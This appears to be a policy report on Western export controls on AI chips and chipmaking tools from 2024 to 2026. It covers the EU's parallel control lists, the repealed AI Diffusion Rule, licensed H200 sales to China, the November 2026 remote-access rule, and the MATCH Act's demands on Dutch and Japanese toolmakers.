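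All the member states notified the Commission of their commitments on 23 May 2025. On 5 June it sent the documents to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. It consulted national experts a week later and adopted the list on 8 September. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The list came into force on 15 November, less than six months after the notification. The EU usually takes longer to make changes that Wassenaar has agreed.

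The broader reading fits the wording of Article 17(1), which refers to what states have accepted, not what a regime has decided. It fits less well with the opening of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which places decisions on the list "within the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls". Cyprus is a further complication because it is the only EU state outside the Arrangement and cannot have accepted anything as a member. This may be why the regulation uses the phrase "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Parliament and the Council let the update pass, which shows political support but does not settle the legal question.

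The Commission's method also relied on the agreement of all 27 EU governments. If one had refused, the Commission would have had a much weaker claim that the member states had accepted a common commitment. Agreement should be easier among these 27 than among the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include Russia, but a single reluctant government could still hold up an addition.

EU entry numbers show where each control comes from. Numbers from 001 to 099 after the letter indicate Wassenaar controls, and other ranges indicate controls from the missile, nuclear and chemical regimes. Items added on the basis of the member states' own commitments have numbers in the 500s, as Hogan Lovells explains. The 500 series serves the same purpose as the American 900 series, and would let the Commission move an item to an ordinary Wassenaar number if Russia dropped its objection.

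The 2025 update removed the gap between lists but did not create a single EU policy on sales to China, because national authorities still decide whether to grant each licence. The update probably also gave more member states a claim to the American exception, if BIS considered the EU's technical limits equivalent.

### The 2026 update and advanced computing chips

The Commission used the same method again in the update that took effect on 20 November 2026, so what had looked like an emergency measure in 2025 was becoming routine. In *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*, a comparison of the two years for Swiss exporters, Bollhalder (2026) observes that the EU now tightens controls on certain fields of technology every year.

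The chipmaking entry, 3B501, grew the most. Besides the mask and cleaning equipment, AEB lists more equipment for EUV lithography and machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals that can replace older materials in very fine wiring. Other additions to the EU list include semiconductor power switches, equipment for producing silicon carbide fibres, 3D printers that work with energetic materials such as explosives and propellants, and technology for developing compressors for gas turbine engines.

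The update also extended the EU's controls on advanced computing chips. According to the Brussels Times, the new items include chips with "one or more digital processing units", a phrase that also appears in the American entry for AI chips, though the performance limits may differ. AEB lists the expanded set of integrated circuits under 3A501, a 500-series number, so the additions came from the member states' own commitments, not from a Wassenaar decision.

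Few European companies design chips that compete with Nvidia's, so the control will affect European products less than American ones passing through Europe. Previously, a dealer in an EU country who wanted to resell listed chips to China had to worry mainly about American law. National customs and licensing officers can now also act under EU law, without waiting for BIS.

Some EU countries still keep their own control lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had published the national lists still in force, which came from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Finnish list covers graphics processors and tensor processing units, both of which developers use for AI. Governments that want to move faster or further than the other 26 member states still act alone, and the Dutch control on older immersion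 lithography machines is the clearest example.

The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so it has to make its changes separately. It laid further changes before Parliament on 3 November 2026, due to take effect on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Because the lists are separate, each government outside the EU has to repeat the legal work, and exporters have to check whether the lists still match.

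### Expelling Russia

Expelling Russia would probably need its own consent, and Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch of CSIS add that an attempt could alienate other members and turn "minus one" into "minus several". The closest precedent they offer is Venezuela's indefinite suspension from the South American trade bloc Mercosur in 2016, and they consider such cases rare.

Expelling Russia would also achieve less now than in 2022. Governments that want the blocked controls have found ways to adopt them, and those that do not could still veto them without Russia. The main gain would be convenience, because a single decision could again update 41 national lists.

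### Founding a successor

Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, has made one of the most detailed cases for a new regime. He and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed it in a 2022 article, "COCOM's Daughter". He argued for it again in Senate testimony in February 2023, published as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

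Wolf would keep Wassenaar and add a fifth regime to the existing four. The new regime would adopt controls of the traditional kind that Russia and its allies block. It would also deal with matters that the existing regimes were never designed for, such as strategic competition, economic security and the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses.

Wolf argues that the foreign direct product rule works only while foreign firms depend on American technology, and that each use of the rule gives them a reason to replace that technology. The United States may have no such leverage over AI software and data. Allied controls last longer, in his view, but many allies lacked the legal powers to impose them when he wrote. European governments had to "shoehorn" their controls on Russia into sanctions law.

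He therefore proposed ten standards for allied export control agencies, which allies could adopt before forming a regime or without forming one. Governments should be able to control unlisted items quickly, restrict particular buyers and countries, and regulate what their own citizens do abroad. They should also coordinate licensing decisions, share intelligence about violations, reduce the burden on trade with one another, and avoid using export controls as protectionism.

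Wolf lists nine objections he had heard to a new regime. The practical ones are that officials are already overstretched, that no country has a clear idea of what the regime would cover or who would belong, and that agreement on general principles tends to fade, so temporary coalitions may work better. Others are that China could punish the firms of member countries, that it could tell non-aligned states a rich club was hoarding technology, and that allied officials dislike naming targets. A government might also see no benefit in joining if its companies could take the business that American firms gave up under US restrictions. Some critics feared that a new regime would damage arms control in the existing ones, and others would rather reform Wassenaar. Wolf considers these concerns valid but not insurmountable, and he left detailed answers for later work.

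The lists adopted since then weaken some of these objections. Overstretched officials did find time to write them, and the American exception gives governments at least a small incentive to take part. But the governments succeeded largely by avoiding the hardest part of Wolf's plan. They listed goods for all destinations, used texts that experts had already discussed, and named no target. Their success suggests that the first of his two tasks is feasible, but it is little evidence about the second, on which European governments remain much more cautious than Washington.

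Junusova and Reinsch are more doubtful about founding a new regime. They argue that dissolving the Wassenaar Arrangement could undermine the laws that many countries base on its lists. This is a strong objection to replacing Wassenaar, but not to adding a regime alongside it, as Wolf proposes. Their other concerns do apply to Wolf's proposal. European governments fear that a new group would openly target China, and would want assurance that its controls did not mainly benefit American firms. A smaller group might also lack Wassenaar's reach, since India and Turkey are members, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel follow similar lists from outside.

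### Keeping Wassenaar and adding parallel lists

The CSIS paper describes the American system of licence exceptions as the most promising option for now, and says it already works like a multilateral regime. For the longer term, it suggests smaller groups modelled on the G7 that include technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. It describes existing groups such as the Quad and AUKUS (the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States) as too narrow.

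The paper also identifies risks. BIS and its partners need to know which companies make what, or they will leave out an important supplier. If partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may go back to extending its own law abroad. The paper, published in November 2024 after Donald Trump's election, warns that the new administration might have to accept the limits of an "America First" policy for the approach to work.

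The arrangement hardly qualifies as a regime. BIS alone decides which countries qualify for the American exception, and the partners have no vote on what it lists next. Wassenaar members have committed to report certain refusals to one another, but only for items on the Wassenaar lists. EU law requires member states to consult one another before approving a sale that another has refused, so the lack of a reporting commitment for other items matters most between the EU and countries such as Japan, Canada and the United States.

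The first parallel lists drew on proposals that experts had discussed at Wassenaar, and the EU still describes its additions as commitments made by Wassenaar members. The Arrangement therefore seems to have kept its role as a drafting forum, even where it cannot adopt the result. Russia attends the same meetings and learns what the others want to control. A separate forum would avoid that, but its members would soon face the questions about membership and purpose that Wolf's critics raised. The United States has reportedly restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings since March 2025, which could leave other governments to draft the technical limits that BIS compares its own against.

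## American rules on which countries may buy AI chips, 2025 and 2026

The shared export control lists of 2024 covered quantum computers and chipmaking tools but not AI chips. The United States continued to decide alone who could buy AI chips, and it rewrote its rules several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

BIS had begun to treat chipmaking equipment and chips differently. In December 2024 it claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment, but waived the licence requirement for exports from countries with equivalent controls, according to the law firm Cleary. Its January 2025 chip rule relied instead on its own list of trusted countries.

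### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, those above the main limits of 2023, to any country. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, so that American law also covered a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Brazil.

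A buyer's chances then depended on its country. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* sets out three groups:

- **Close allies.** Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan had broad access through exceptions to the licence requirement.
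- **The middle tier.** Every other country that was not barred could buy chips up to a national cap. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number at about 120.
- **The barred tier.** This held Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

The cap limited total computing power, so the number of chips a country could buy depended on the model. BIS allotted each middle-tier country a total processing performance of 790 million for a set period, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end processors. A country that bought only Nvidia's older A100, which scores 4,992 per chip, could have bought about 158,000 of them.

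BIS also controlled the export of AI model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would refuse by default to license exports outside the group of close allies.

Matching American export controls did not determine a country's tier. Slovenia qualified in December 2024 for the American exception covering quantum computers and chip tools, but six weeks later BIS put it in the middle tier. South Korea and Taiwan had not qualified, yet BIS counted both as close allies. Their central role in making AI chips probably mattered more.

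### Allies in the middle tier

Seventeen of the 27 EU members were in the middle tier, including the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece. India, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, was also in this tier, as were Singapore and Malaysia, according to the law firm KWM's *AI race heats up*. The tiers divided the EU's single market, so a German dealer reselling AI chips to a Polish customer would have had to fit the sale within Poland's cap or find an exception.

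These governments had little leverage, because no other supplier offered comparable chips, but they complained. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule was dropped "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". Because industry also protested, it is hard to tell how much the allies influenced the decision. The rule would also have limited American cloud companies to placing no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier. MIDF Research, a Malaysian research house quoted by TechNode Global, welcomed the end of that limit.

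### Dropped in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

According to *Advanced compute resources* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised to repeal it formally and issue a replacement. Both steps took 18 months.

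In the meantime the rule stayed in the regulations without effect, and exporters disagreed about what else had lapsed with it. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but some companies acted as if that requirement had lapsed too. Asia Times reported that many Chinese firms rushed to set up data centres in Singapore and Malaysia and bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. Industry estimates cited by Reuters suggest that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries this way.

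In June 2026 BIS stated that it had never suspended the licence requirement for advanced chip sales involving companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the policy of non-enforcement applied only to sales that did not involve these companies. The administration called the statement a clarification, which avoided admitting that there had been a loophole. BIS did not order data centres to switch off chips they already had.

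### The H20 and H200 sales to China

While the rules for other countries were in doubt, the Trump administration began to allow more sales to China itself, starting with the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2023 limits. The administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, but said in July that it would grant licences. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China.

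The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and BIS would previously have presumed to refuse it. Trump approved its sale to China late in 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the chips that benefited. The text in the Federal Register attached several conditions:

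- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company had shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s to American users, it could send at most 200,000 to China.
- The sales could not take factory capacity away from equally or more advanced chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, so that barred organisations could not use the chips remotely.
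- A third party in the United States had to test every shipment before export.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had agreed to route H200 chips bound for China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The H20 payment had been a share of revenue rather than a tariff.

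For months the policy produced few deliveries. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing but that both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade. China also required import licences, and in August it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

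Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full price of all of them, the government collected about $600 million. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Kress's announcement did not change BIS's policy, so on paper BIS still reviews such licences case by case.

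The United States could bar these sales, permit them or charge for them without any ally's agreement. It has much less freedom to act alone on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy an AI chip could still rent access to one through a data centre abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a customer in Shanghai train models on them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl.

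The administration closed much of the remote-access gap by regulation. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS announced it, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. BIS stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

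The rule controls chips according to how a data centre will use them, without redefining renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, which is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or about 760 of the high-end chips in Perkins Coie's estimate. This threshold is 1.5 per cent of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country.

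Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to evade:

- Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.
- A later change of use can require a licence. Suppose an operator buys 5,000 high-end chips for local customers and a year afterwards rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator then needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export.
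- There is no de minimis threshold, so a restricted American chip inside a foreign-made server stays under the rule.

A Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would work better for running existing models.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The exemption depends on what the customer runs, and the same chips could also train a language model, so an operator needs to know both who owns its customers and what they are doing.

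Data centres that were already renting out significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deals are contestable, which is unsurprising because BIS had treated remote access as outside its rules for 17 years.

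### Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to five named countries, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS said the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

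None of the five belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so a common entry on AI chips would not have applied to them.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. Because the exemption depends on ownership, two data centres in Johor can face different rules for the same chip. The exemption excludes allies' companies, so a Japanese or German company building a data centre in Malaysia does not qualify, even though it could buy the chips at home without an American licence.

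The table shows how the treatment of buyers outside China changed for the most powerful chips.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | May 2025 to November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish company in Poland | National cap | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | National cap | No licence | Licence |
| American company in Malaysia | Licence or exception, with limits for large cloud firms | No licence | No licence, but regular reports |
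| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence | Licence, though many buyers ignored the requirement | Licence |

The rule also affects chip designers. Factories and packaging firms that handle advanced chips must presume that a design is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country subject to the licence requirement. A start-up in Singapore may therefore have to satisfy American requirements before TSMC can make its chip in Taiwan.

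BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the caps and the control on model weights. But Morrison Foerster points out that it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Exports to most countries need no licence today, but BIS could require one again without first extending its jurisdiction.

### Threats to governments and their replies

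The 2024 licence exception rewarded governments for adopting controls like the American ones, whereas the November 2026 rule relies on threats. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The text from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the possible consequences as restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. An import restriction would hurt exporters with no connection to chips. BIS has not said how much enforcement a country would need to avoid these measures.

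Singapore's ministries were studying the rule and had been "engaging relevant U.S. authorities" about its scope and implementation (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*).

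Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told data-centre operators on 18 November to comply with the American rules. But Malaysia was still asking Washington to clarify the requirements that day, and planned to notify its 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

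Two weeks later Johari told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the rule because they lacked records of who was buying the chips. He had asked the United States for a list of the importers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). His request shows a practical weakness in penalising a government for failing to stop evasion, since American suppliers and BIS may know more about the buyers than the government does.

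The same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but not conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing and producing for their own market. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had put this to Trump in Manila. The November rule covers chips going to Malaysia, not chips made there, so Anwar was probably describing a wider trade negotiation.

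### Consultation and matching rules

Public accounts of how the November rule was written mention the Treasury and the National Security Council but no foreign government. Singapore's contacts with Washington may have begun before the rule was published, though its ministries did not say so. Malaysia asked for clarification, which suggests it had not seen the details. BIS did brief its allies before issuing the October 2022 rules.

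Malaysia had already adopted a nearly matching control in 2025, when it began requiring permits for AI chips leaving the country, according to Baker Botts' *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*. It acted under American pressure. Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025) reported a former BIS official's view that the permits might persuade Washington to relax its restrictions. Instead, Malaysia became one of the five countries that need a licence. The permits also don't cover renting, since the chips stay in Malaysia while a customer abroad uses them.

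The nearest allied equivalent is the EU's new control-list entry on advanced computing chips, which took effect one day after the American rule. It requires a licence when listed chips leave the EU, but it does not control renting them out within the EU. A Frankfurt data centre that buys AI chips to serve a large Chinese customer therefore falls under the American licence requirement but needs no licence under the EU list.

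## American claims of authority over allied chipmaking tools

The United States can control AI chips alone, but since 2023 it has relied on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies' chipmaking tools. In December 2024 BIS wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule broad enough to cover almost any chipmaking tool in the world, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would make BIS override the exemption for any toolmaking ally that failed to match American controls by a deadline.

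### How one chip can bring a machine under American law

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, though companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of it. The bureau had found that Chinese firms were still buying tools made outside the United States that depended on American technology somewhere in their supply chain.

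Under earlier versions of the foreign direct product rule, American jurisdiction depended on how a factory had made the finished product. Under the December 2024 rule it can also depend on the parts inside. The rule covers a listed tool if any of these is true:

- The tool is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- It comes from a plant whose main equipment is such a product.
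- It contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.

The condition about components makes the rule broad, because chipmaking tools contain chips and nearly every chip plant uses some American equipment. BIS therefore told exporters to treat even one chip in a listed tool as a warning sign that the rule applies, and to resolve the question before shipping. For example, a Japanese etching machine could come under American law because it contains a cheap controller chip from Taiwan.

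BIS also set the de minimis threshold for American content at zero for the affected tools when they contain a listed American chip. Otherwise, a tool with a Taiwanese chip made on American equipment would have needed a licence, while the same tool with a chip made in Texas might not have.

The equipment covered depends on the buyer. For buyers in China generally, the rule covers only the most advanced tools. Officials told CSIS that for DUV lithography this meant machines at least as capable as ASML's NXT:2000i, which leaves out some immersion machines (*Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*). For Chinese companies that BIS has specially marked on its blacklist, the rule covers many more tools, including some that are also useful for older chips. BIS added 140 organisations to the blacklist at the same time, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries.

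CSIS points out that the same logic could extend to every chipmaking tool, even a Chinese machine containing only Chinese chips, because Chinese chip plants use American equipment too. Washington aimed the rule at American and allied companies, which have much more to lose by breaking American law. It did not expect Chinese firms at home to comply.

### Why BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea

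An exporter outside the United States does not need a US licence for the most advanced tools if it is in one of the 33 countries that BIS listed, which include Japan, Australia, Britain and most of the EU. It is also exempt if it is in a country with equivalent controls, meaning that the country lists the same tool and applies the same licensing policy. Neither exemption applies to a company with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

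BIS wrote that the exempt governments have the legal authority to control the tools and belong to multilateral export control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Membership in the Arrangement cannot have been enough for an exemption, because South Korea is also a member and is not on the exempt list.

CSIS describes the exemption as a reward for countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that had aligned their own controls with American policy. That probably does not explain why BIS exempted most of the other 31 countries. Only 14 foreign countries had by then qualified for the September 2024 licence exception, which covered a different set of items. A few countries make most of the world's chipmaking tools, so BIS risked little by exempting the rest.

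South Korea did pose a risk, because it has toolmakers that could replace American suppliers of certain deposition machines and it had not adopted equivalent controls. Officials told CSIS that the prospect of an exemption gave Seoul an incentive to join the understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. But Seoul might prefer to stay out, according to CSIS, because China has less reason to retaliate against South Korea if American law, rather than the Korean government, stops a sale. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are also missing from the list.

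The equivalence test is stricter than the one BIS had set three months earlier, which compared only technical limits. But the 33 listed countries are exempt from the new test. The Dutch government could therefore approve a sale that BIS would have refused, and the exporter would still not need an American licence.

The exemption also depends on where the machine is shipped from. ASML can ship a machine to China from the Netherlands under Dutch law alone, but it would need an American licence to ship it from a warehouse in Singapore. CSIS thinks allied governments have some reason to welcome this. ASML was threatening in early 2024 to move out of the Netherlands, and the rule made moving less attractive because American controls would still apply to its exports from most places outside the exempt group. American toolmakers had been expanding production abroad for similar reasons, and the rule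 made clear that it covered a machine they built in Malaysia and sold to China through a distributor there.

A few days after BIS issued the rule, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said she was working with allies because she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". The rule shows that BIS was also prepared to use its own authority where an ally had not acted.

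### Immersion machines and the servicing gap

By 2026 many members of Congress thought the allies had been given enough time. These members focused on the fact that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell some immersion DUV machines in China and service machines already there.

SMIC has no EUV machines. According to CSIS, it makes 7 nanometre chips, including AI chips for Huawei, by using repeated exposures on immersion machines. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not cover the least accurate of these machines and still allow the others to be exported with a licence.

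Controls that depend on what a plant makes also rely on buyers telling the truth. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by CSIS, wrote that SMIC was buying tools supposedly for 28 nanometre chips and using them for 7 nanometre ones. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had obtained American equipment through shell companies. A ban on selling a tool to anyone in China avoids this problem but also cuts off plants that really make older chips.

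Servicing is a wider gap. Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service equipment in Chinese plants even if the two governments would no longer allow its sale. American toolmakers cannot do this work at advanced plants there.

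BIS already has some power over servicing and upgrades. Its December 2024 guidance warned that a company may break American law by servicing or upgrading a tool if it knows the tool was exported without a required licence. The warning does not cover machines that ASML sold legally, including the immersion machines it shipped before the Dutch controls began.

The damage a servicing ban would do to Chinese chipmakers is uncertain. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected tools could stop working within a year. But ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, and Chinese chipmakers could employ those engineers directly. Replacement parts would be harder to find. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Chinese supplier such as Beijing RSLaser might supply lasers instead, and unauthorised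 dealers already sell copied parts.

ChinaTalk expects Chinese plants to keep running at first. It also says that if the lithography machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for some years, because Chinese firms have no comparable replacement. Those firms are much closer to the leading edge in etching and deposition. A ban would therefore probably reduce output gradually, and how much would depend on whether the allies also stopped supplying lasers and other parts.

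### What the original MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). It sets out the following steps, counting the days from when the bill becomes law:

1. Within 60 days, the head of BIS and the secretary of state list the tools that need controls. These are tools that China and other "countries of concern" do not make in high volume to the standard of the market leader. The list has to include all immersion DUV machines, whatever their overlay, along with certain etching and deposition tools.
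2. In the same review, the officials list the Chinese plants that need controls. These include any advanced chip plant, except existing ones that foreign companies own and run. They also include every plant with past or present ties to Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, any Chinese toolmaker or the companies named in an earlier defence law, which are SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT.
3. Negotiations start as soon as the bill becomes law. American officials ask each toolmaking ally to control the listed tools throughout China and to refuse both exports to the listed plants and servicing there.
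4. By day 150, the officials either certify to Congress that all the allies have done this or name those that have not.
5. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the secretaries of defence and energy agree.
6. Without a certification, the officials must extend American control to the tools of every ally they have named. They must also refuse licences for servicing at the listed plants.

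The bill defines servicing broadly to cover both remote and on-site work, including installation, repairs, software updates, training and advice on maintenance.

The bill's definition of a foreign tool that the United States can control is close to the December 2024 rule's. It includes tools with any controlled American content and tools containing chips presumably made with American technology. Officials could also restrict essential American parts rather than claim authority over the whole machine. That could be effective against a lithography machine, since its light source may come from the United States.

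BIS could do most of this today by changing its own regulations, but the bill would require it to. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, officials currently have to assess each subsidiary of a blacklisted company separately and may approve licences. Under the original bill, the restrictions would automatically cover any new subsidiary or joint venture.

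The officials may lift the American controls once an ally's own rules match them, and must restore them within 60 days if they find that the ally has materially weakened its rules. ChinaTalk describes the bill as making export controls almost permanent, but under its text the act would expire after five years.

### The committee text and the version for the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). Members worked from a replacement text that gives the allies more time than the original bill and requires less on servicing (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June Baumgartner proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*,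 2026).

| | Original House bill | Committee text, April | Text for the House defence bill, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to list tools and plants | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days, consulting allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Exports to listed plants | Allies refuse licences | Allies presume refusal | Allies presume refusal |
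| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, no policy of refusal | Licence required, no policy of refusal |
| Chinese companies named in the opening findings | 15 | None | None |

The servicing change matters most to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The original bill would require them to stop work at the listed plants, while the later texts would let a licensing officer approve routine maintenance and refuse an upgrade. Some doubt remains because one clause would require officials to certify each year that servicing applications are reviewed "under the same standard". That could mean that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike, or that servicing should face the same presumption of refusal as exports. The first reading fits better with the June text's definition, which attaches the presumption to exports and requires only a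 licence for servicing.

The committee text is tougher in other respects. It lists removing allied countries' existing exemptions as one way to extend American control, and doing so would undo part of the December 2024 arrangement. It would also require BIS to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, setting out their new obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

As concessions to diplomacy, the June text requires American officials to consult allies when choosing the tools and plants, and lets those officials report to Congress confidentially. An allied government could then accept a stricter licensing policy without announcing it, much as the Netherlands and Japan may have done in 2023.

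The Senate bill was initially stricter on servicing. The text published by the U.S. Congress tells officials to ask allies to deny servicing licences as a matter of policy, but also to consider "positive incentives" for allies that cooperate. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act. The two chambers therefore had to reconcile different deadlines and servicing rules. The text was still under negotiation in late November, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the trade newspaper Digitimes.

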